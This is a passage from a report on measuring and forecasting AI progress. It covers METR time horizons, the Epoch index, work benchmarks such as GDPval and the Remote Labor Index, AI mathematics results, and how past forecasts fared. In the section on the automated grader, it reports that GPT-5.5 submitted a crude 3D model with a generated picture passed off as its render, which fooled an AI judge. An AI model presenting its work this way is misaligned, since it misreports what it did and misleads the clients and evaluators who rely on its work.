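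An earlier note from METR (2026) describes a related problem in which doing better on very hard tasks can *lower* a model's 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is calculated from the same two numbers, h and β, as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement of reliability.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks can matter as much. Leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model did very well on a few optimisation problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

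Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long, which is the opposite of what METR found. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and Moss argues that the hard ones shorten the horizon more than the easy ones lengthen it. One of METR's alternative methods averages a model's success rate over tasks of similar length, which requires no assumption about how difficulty varies. Across all the methods, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by about a factor of two. A tenfold error therefore seems too large if the aim is to describe average success on these tasks, though an employer with one particular job in mind has good reason to care about the variation in difficulty.

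Moss estimates that even a tenfold error would change forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it would shift every model's horizon by a similar amount.

The shape of the growth curve is harder to settle. METR found that steady doubling fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which gets steeper until it reaches infinity on a particular date. But Moss contends that there isn't enough data to distinguish between several plausible growth curves, and the shorter doubling time since 2024 already fits steady doubling less well. Curves that are close together over the past few years can give very different forecasts for a few years ahead.

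### Whether human time is a good measure of difficulty

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning as an example of a task that takes people seconds but is hard for AI systems. Other tasks would take people a very long time but are easy for AI systems. The paper therefore concludes that the time a task takes people cannot explain every improvement in AI, although the clear trend suggests that METR is measuring something real.

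Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how difficult each of METR's tasks was for AI, based largely on which systems had solved it, and comparing that difficulty with the time humans need. The two rise together, except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Letting the curve bend there gave better predictions on tasks left out of the fitting, by all twelve of the study's measures of accuracy.

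Most of the improvement was for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons were 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves were nearly the same as the old ones.

The study also gave each system an ability score that doesn't use minutes. Each extra point multiplies a system's odds of success by the same factor on every task. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the study's own corrected horizons did. The steady climb on METR's chart is therefore not just a result of measuring difficulty in human time.

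Nobody knows how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI when tasks are much longer. None of the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed was longer than about 30 hours. If week-long tasks are barely harder for AI than day-long ones, horizons could rise quickly without much improvement in the models. If they are much harder, horizons could stall while the models keep getting better.

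#### Errors in the human times

People work at very different speeds. METR's March note estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

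*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) makes a correction in the other direction. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts. If half the people who try a task give up, that average understates how long the task would take a typical person. Accounting for the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections might roughly cancel out, but nobody has applied them together.

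Including the uncertainty in human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. ErnestScribbler also calculated that if the people METR timed were systematically too fast or too slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, horizons grow by that much in only about four months.

None of these variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. One bias that ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR may have a larger effect. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary engineer would need. Recent horizons would then be too low compared with older ones, and the true trend would be faster than METR's.

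The estimated times in the November set could cause the opposite problem. Suppose METR estimated the length of last year's tasks correctly but overestimated this year's week-long tasks by a factor of two. Horizons would then have grown fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, and the doubling time would be 5.2 months instead of 3.6. The doubling time changes because the error grows with task length. It would stay the same if METR had overestimated every task by the same factor.

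### Other kinds of work

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model might complete a programming task that takes a person a day, yet fail at an office task that takes a few minutes.

The method also fails for some tasks. In the same work, METR found that how long people took hardly predicted whether models could answer questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian, who describe this result, explain that if long tasks are no harder for AI than short ones, a model's horizon can increase greatly even when its abilities have barely changed.

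Results from mathematics are more encouraging. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculated horizons from a well-known collection of math problems that are solved by programming. It compared METR's curve with one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. However, the study treats these horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on which problems are chosen and whose times represent human performance.

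Even within software, estimates of how long tasks take people can change the measured trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified and got a doubling time of about 70 days, about half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. The SWE-bench times were estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the project a little would take. METR suspects that they understate how long an outsider would need for the easy tasks, which would make early models look weaker and progress look faster.

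The best check from outside METR comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had tested more than 30 leading systems by late 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* applies METR's method to AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in code. In early 2023, models had an even chance of completing tasks that would take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they could do tasks that would take an expert more than an hour. AISI puts the doubling time at roughly eight months and calls this an upper bound, so progress may be faster.

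That is close to METR's original seven months but slower than its later figure of 131 days for a similar period. The institute's times are expert estimates and its data covers models only up to October 2025, so the comparison can't show whether cybersecurity has kept up with other software work since then. But it does show that the rapid growth is not limited to METR's tasks.

The institute also reports a simpler measure, which needs no fitted curve. In late 2023, the best models completed less than 5% of its software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. This measure is easy to check, but it will stop being useful once models complete nearly all of these tasks, and a new one with longer tasks will then be needed.

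### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index addresses the same problem by combining the results of many existing benchmarks instead of building one large set of tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that benchmarks fail to distinguish between models at the bottom of the scale as well as at the top, since a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. Models improve quickly, so their scores spend little time between the two extremes.

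The index joins benchmarks together through models that have taken more than one of them, using item-response theory, a set of statistical methods also used for school exams. A simple version of the formula is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The computer estimates all of these at once from a large table of scores.

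An invented example with a = 1 shows what this achieves:

| | Easy benchmark (D = 0) | Hard benchmark (D = 4.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (C = 0) | 50% | 1% |
| Model B (C = 2.2) | 90% | 10% |
| Model C (C = 4.4) | 99% | 50% |

Most of the progress seems to come between models A and B on the easy benchmark, but between B and C on the hard one. Fitting both benchmarks together puts B midway between A and C. It also lets us compare A with C, even though neither benchmark has both in its useful range.

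This lets the index cover more kinds of ability over a longer period than any single benchmark. But Nguyen and Fithian note that its points don't correspond to anything outside the index. An employer can make sense of a five-hour horizon, but not of a 14-point gain. The gaps between scores also depend on the formula and on which benchmarks are included, so the index is better at ranking models than at measuring how far apart they are. If most of the benchmarks test coding and mathematics, progress on the index will largely reflect progress in those two areas.

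#### Whether progress has accelerated

The index's top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, faster than before. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in several measures of progress and found it in three of them, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models have to solve without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on solving problems without tools, so the result fits the idea that progress sped up mainly where developers could train on checkable answers. However, Epoch AI could have missed a real acceleration because the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

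Progress may have accelerated again since late 2025, at least at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of the company. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Progress on the Epoch index since October 2025 was also about twice as fast as before.

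This is compatible with a steady rise of 14 points a year for the best models overall. A rise of about 9 points in the first year and 19 in the second would also average 14, and a straight line drawn through both years would not show the change. A company that is catching up with or overtaking its rivals can also speed up while the frontier as a whole does not.

Anyone can compare the models' benchmark scores, but outsiders cannot yet check how much of the recent gain came from AI doing the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

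## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

A benchmark needs complete instructions and a way to mark the answer, and many jobs have neither. An employee may have to find out what a client wants, pick the current file from several old versions, and hand in something that only another person can judge. Forecasts about jobs and scientific discovery concern this kind of work, so basing them on benchmark scores may make them too optimistic. There are already signs of a gap between benchmark scores and usable work. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, and the models that met 65% of Epoch AI's criteria for office work produced no acceptable work.

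Several groups have responded by building tests that are closer to paid work.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, based on their own work in 44 occupations. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to use a price list and a web search to write a quotation that meets World Health Organization standards.

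For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared unlabeled work by an AI and a professional. Each comparison took more than an hour. Some of the AI work still contained clues to its source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work was at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 led in 2025 with 47.6%. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

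In GDPval's comparisons, experts now prefer the AI's work in most cases, but the tasks are unusually self-contained. Each request contains all the context a worker would need, and the model never has to ask a colleague, learn a company's own software or respond to comments. GDPval also tested models with some of the context removed, and they did worse, which is direct evidence that self-contained tasks overstate how well models would do at real work. Two experts who judged the same pair of documents agreed only 71% of the time, so many wins and losses depend on who is judging. A win also means only that the work was better than one professional's attempt, and an editor might reject both.

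Some of the models' faults were easy to fix. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made contained stray black squares. The researchers told the model to look at its files before handing them in, and the squares disappeared. That instruction, together with other advice on checking and formatting, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Part of the gap between benchmarks and office work may therefore close simply because companies learn to give better instructions.

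### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for clients on the website Upwork. Brand and Burnham report that the projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average and cost the clients about $600. Most involve pictures, video, sound or 3D models. One was to make a model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations of their features, and another was to write a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain".

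The best agent's pass rate rose from 2.5% (6 projects) in October 2025 to 15.8% (38 projects) in July 2026, probably partly because testing conditions improved. The first agents had one hour per project and little useful software. The July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work until it was satisfactory or the budget ran out.

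Comparing the July models with one another avoids most of this problem. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5 passed 6.3% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others $50, because its tokens cost more. The near-doubling from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is good evidence of real progress, though Fable 5 still failed about 84% of the projects.

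#### Longer projects are not harder

On the Remote Labor Index, AI success rates stay flat or rise slightly as tasks take people longer. This conflicts with the assumption behind METR's time horizon that tasks become harder for AI as they take people longer.

One reason is that work that takes people a long time isn't always hard for AI systems, and quick work isn't always easy for them. A freelancer may spend days on the small details of an illustration that a model can draw in minutes, while a skilled musician can quickly transcribe a short piece of music, which current models still can't do. The mix of fields matters too. If the short projects are mostly music transcription and the long ones mostly illustration, AI systems will succeed more often on longer projects, even if longer illustrations are harder for them than shorter ones.

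A horizon measured on software therefore can't be applied to freelance work in general. A model with a 29-hour horizon on METR's tasks might pass far fewer than half of these projects, even though that horizon, read literally, implies it would pass about half.

#### The automated grader

Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The center set the judge's pass mark so that four older models had the same combined pass rate as under human judging, 3.3%. It then tried the judge on newer models.

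| | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated the newer models' pass rates by factors of 2.9 and 2.3. Judging a 3D project properly requires opening it in the right program and inspecting the shapes, and AI agents are still weak at using such programs. For a bathroom design, for example, GPT-5.5 made a crude, malformed 3D model but supplied an attractive picture from an image generator as its "render", so a judge that looks only at the picture will pass the design.

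The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it exaggerated how much the newer ones had improved. The two newer models passed about twice as many projects as the older ones by the human marks, but about six times as many by the AI judge's. A grader that wrongly passes better models' work more often will make steady progress look like a sudden acceleration.

### JobBench and cluttered files

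*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is based on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. Its 130 tasks, in 35 occupations, all come from duties that workers would like to hand over.

Reporters most wanted help checking facts against several sources. GDPval gives the model a packet of sources and an article to edit. JobBench gives the agent several years of water-quality data and federal guidance, and the agent has to work out which communities exceeded the limits before it writes anything. The files can contradict one another.

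An average task has about 36 yes-or-no marking criteria, grouped into chains of reasoning. A chain earns points only if the agent meets every criterion in it, so an agent that finds the right figure by the wrong method gets nothing. If an agent has an independent 85% chance of meeting each criterion in a chain of five, it completes the chain only 44% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on the harder half of the tasks, at 45.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 42.7%. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scored 21.9% with the same agent software. Progress on cluttered work was therefore also fast, though it started from a lower level.

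The agents scored low mostly because they were inconsistent. Li and colleagues kept a task only if their trial agents had together completed more than 90% of its chains over several attempts. Nearly every part of the benchmark was therefore completed by at least one agent on at least one attempt, but no single agent earned even half the points on the harder tasks. This selection also makes JobBench easier than real work, where tasks that no agent can do still have to be done.

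Brand and Burnham describe another such test, APEX-Agents, in which AI agents work on banking, consulting and law problems in folders cluttered with duplicate and irrelevant files.

| | Average human time | Files supplied | Who marks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Only what is needed | Experts | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Many irrelevant ones | AI with a checklist | 30% (February 2026) |
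| JobBench, harder half | Not given | Several, sometimes in conflict | AI with a checklist | 45.9% (2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Only what is needed | People | 15.8% (July 2026) |

APEX-Agents has shorter tasks than GDPval but much lower scores, which suggests that clutter matters. The comparison is imperfect, because APEX-Agents used language models to make its tasks harder. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores higher on such benchmarks to be more useful, but mainly as an assistant for separate tasks. Even a perfect score would not show that AI could do a whole job, because someone else has already decided what each task should be.

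### OpenAI's own researchers

The next step beyond a realistic benchmark is to record what happens when people give AI their actual work. OpenAI did this with its own researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
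|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rates behind these averages vary widely by kind of work, from the 79% Udinmwen reports on training-run checks to 25% on complex coding for the software that runs finished models.

When OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September, it cited multi-day tasks that show its agents at their best, rather than the usual performance shown in the table. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

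An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a lot of work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and writing the request and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, delegating first and doing the task by hand after a failure takes an average of 20 + 0.54 × 180 minutes, or just under two hours. Delegating saves time on average at any success rate above 11%, provided the researcher can recognise a failure within those 20 minutes.

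OpenAI's researchers behave as though this is roughly right. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months' access to the best agents. Interviewees still complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop".

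#### What people chose to delegate

OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they gave the agents, which could explain some of the improvement. Suppose agents finish 60% of tidy tasks and 10% of messy ones. If 26% of the delegated tasks are tidy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn which tasks suit the agents and raise the tidy share to 72%, the success rate rises to 46% even though the agents haven't improved.

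A shift that large in seven months is unlikely. People may instead give better agents harder work, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving old and new models the same sample of tasks.

### Naam's critique

Naam considers such data the best available evidence on AI's real abilities, and thinks they contradict the charts that many forecasts are based on. Part of the argument is that benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark, so they leave out the vaguer parts of a job, even in computer science.

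Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 for 80% horizons compare the same models on both sides. Using the best models at the start of September instead gives larger ratios. Their index score converts to 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

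#### Replies

Naam lists three objections, the first being that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point, which makes the exact ratios doubtful. But according to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, so there is a gap even if the conversion is wrong.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request under supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings, and the measure differs too much from OpenAI's to compare them directly. Still, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, Anthropic would have to be about 20 months ahead. That is hard to believe when its public models and OpenAI's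 get such similar scores.

The third objection is that some of the tasks are impossible. Even if these make up only 15% of requests, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it will do only on very short tasks.

METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently, which may explain more of the gap than any of the replies above. METR's times are for people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on some of METR's own software, whereas OpenAI's estimates presumably describe researchers who know their own projects. If so, adjusting for this would cut a 33-fold gap to between two and seven times. The adjustment is rough because METR's comparison covered only a few tasks.

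#### The choice of success rate

A rough calculation from the success rates that The Rundown AI reports shows how much depends on the 80% standard. It puts METR's type of curve through the two points for each month, treating the tasks in each range as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

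The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes and has hardly grown. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, at a rate of one doubling every five months. That is faster than METR's original doubling time of seven months and slower than its latest, 3.6 months.

The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures extend it to tasks far shorter than those in the data. Changing delegation is a problem for this calculation too. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam and the forecasters could both be right about the same agents. The agents are attempting longer tasks with some success, but their failures on short tasks have not become much rarer.

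The growth rate matters more for forecasting than the present gap. If horizons on real work double as fast as those on benchmarks, a sevenfold gap delays a forecast by less than a year. If reliable performance grows much more slowly, as Naam finds, the delay grows every year.

### Tests of judgment

People can usually check the outcome of even a messy office task within days, but in much of research, a scientist may not know for years whether an idea was worth pursuing.

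In METR's November tests of this kind of judgment, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did and designed no evaluation that the staff found useful. But Newsroom America also reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, and models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than the standard an evaluation must meet for METR to use it.

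The models are therefore improving at designing evaluations, but a few verbal grades can't be turned into a doubling time. Forecasters have precise growth rates for the work that is easiest to check and almost none for the rest, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The same split appears in METR (2026), which judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, largely because of how well it sped up the training of a small language model. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

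*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good research idea from a worse one, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experts had already compared. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

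The apparent decline may be noise. With 92 pairs, a model that truly agrees with the experts 60% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 70%. But newer models showed no better taste in research on this test, even though they improved greatly on coding and mathematics. The analyses that Hall and Myers cite reached the opposite conclusion about taste in experiments, so the result may depend on whether the models judge a whole proposal or the design of one experiment.

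### Mathematics beyond the benchmarks

In mathematics, by contrast, AI systems have gone well beyond any benchmark and solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, is whether the equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. Three years earlier, OpenAI was announcing that its models were good at grade-school mathematics.

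In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October and by the next day had written it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

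In theoretical computer science, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic type of logic puzzle becomes exponentially slower to solve as it grows. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on it. Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November OpenAI released solutions to two problems in optimisation, the study of finding the best choice under given limits. Huiberts (2026) calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came out the same month.

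A list of famous successes could be selective. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Djbinder (2026) avoids this problem by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the AI results did not come mainly from searching for counterexamples.

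A time horizon can't describe these mathematical results, because nobody knows how long the problems would have taken people. Benchmark scores would also have understated them, since a test made of solved problems can't measure whether a model can solve unsolved ones. The objection that benchmarks exaggerate real ability therefore applies to messy work but not to mathematics, where many people didn't take the benchmark results seriously enough.

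But mathematics suits AI training unusually well. People had already chosen the problems and stated them exactly, and a computer can check a proof. The models did not have to decide which questions were worth asking, a skill closer to what TASTE measures.

A proof is harder to check when it exists only in ordinary mathematical writing. OpenAI released a collection of results on 6 October, with computer-checked versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A proof that Lean has checked in full can't contain such an error. Research proposals and policy reports have no equivalent of Lean, so people have to find the mistakes themselves, and AI systems can produce more work than people have time to read.

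## How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have published predictions about AI for years, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. Their record is an independent test of extrapolation.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of the end of June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a probability distribution for each score, with $5,000 in prize money per question.

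When the forecasts were made, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. They had considered scores this high very unlikely on both tests. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, but resistance to deliberately misleading images improved somewhat more slowly.

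In 2021, forecasters predicted that AI would score above 50% on the MATH benchmark by 2025. This surprised Steinhardt, who had expected slower progress. Google's Minerva model passed 50% in 2022, three years early.

The first miss looked larger by chance, because Google released its result on the day the 2022 question closed. If Google had released it a day later, the official score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But a longer-range forecast was also too low. Steinhardt had paid another team about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and that team gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above the 50.3% that Google reached in 2022.

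Steinhardt then forecast the June 2023 scores himself. He listed likely sources of improvement, such as larger models and more training on mathematics, and estimated how much each would add. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated MMLU again. At one point their median for 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the methods behind two existing models would give 74.2%.

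The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
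|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four failures, so they are not independent. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median specialist expected 600,000, but the true figure was about 10,000.

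Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

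Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025, the subject of the newsletter article that Ho asked Claude to write. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with the results:

| | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
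| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans calling technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were easier than the table suggests, because around the time of the survey OpenAI announced o3, which raised the top scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Revenue was the biggest surprise. Respondents underestimated it, although half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The survey gave them an outdated revenue figure, but that explains only part of the error. If they had tripled the correct figure of $6.4 billion, which was at the high end of the growth rates they used, they would have forecast $19.2 billion, but revenue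 grew almost fivefold.

### Forecasts written as scenarios

A scenario describes the future in detail, so it can be wrong in more ways than a forecast of a single score. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote his best guess for 2022, treated it as true, guessed what would follow in 2023, and continued this way to 2026.

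Kokotajlo predicted that developers would have models write notes to themselves before answering and work together in "bureaucracies", which resemble today's teams of agents. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had asked what the obvious next step was for each technology and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he also predicted US restrictions on chip exports to China, but he expected them in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022.

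An outside reader spent about an hour grading 35 of the predictions for *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” so far* (2025):

| Year predicted | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The grades rest largely on one person's intuition, and some are debatable. For example, the grader marked as wrong the prediction that hype would fade in 2024, but a commenter thought it was exactly right. The grader found the technical predictions generally more accurate than those about society. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps, and new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but neither happened. He also expected developers to train agents on video games, but they used mathematics, coding and web research.

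In his 165-page essay "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He projected that compute and algorithms would each improve about threefold a year, multiplying each other's effect, and that turning chatbots into agents would bring further gains.

The technical forecasts have held up well. Aschenbrenner expected models to master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, within a generation or two. The best score was then 60%, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that it had reached 94.3% by May 2026. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his main predictions as on track, four as open or too early to judge, and one, that freely available models would fall far behind, as wrong. Dubach's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*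 (2026) counts eight confirmed predictions about technology and infrastructure and eight failed ones about politics and economics.

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast shows how much a grade can depend on when it is given. He predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March 2026, *How did Leo do* (2026), an evaluation carried out largely by Claude, called this the clearest miss because the highest figure was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined rate of $100 billion, though neither had reached it alone.

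#### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI agents take over more and more of AI research, and by the end of 2027 they have produced a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of each measure with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so changes predicted to take 12 months were taking about 18. A July note raised the figure to about 75%, or about 16 months.

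The average combines very different results. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

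In August the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70–90%. Some of the improvement may come from a change in what was counted, because the update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which include the SWE-bench miss. It judged the story's account of coding automation in early 2026 very accurate. But the next chapter, in which China merges its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power, had not come true.

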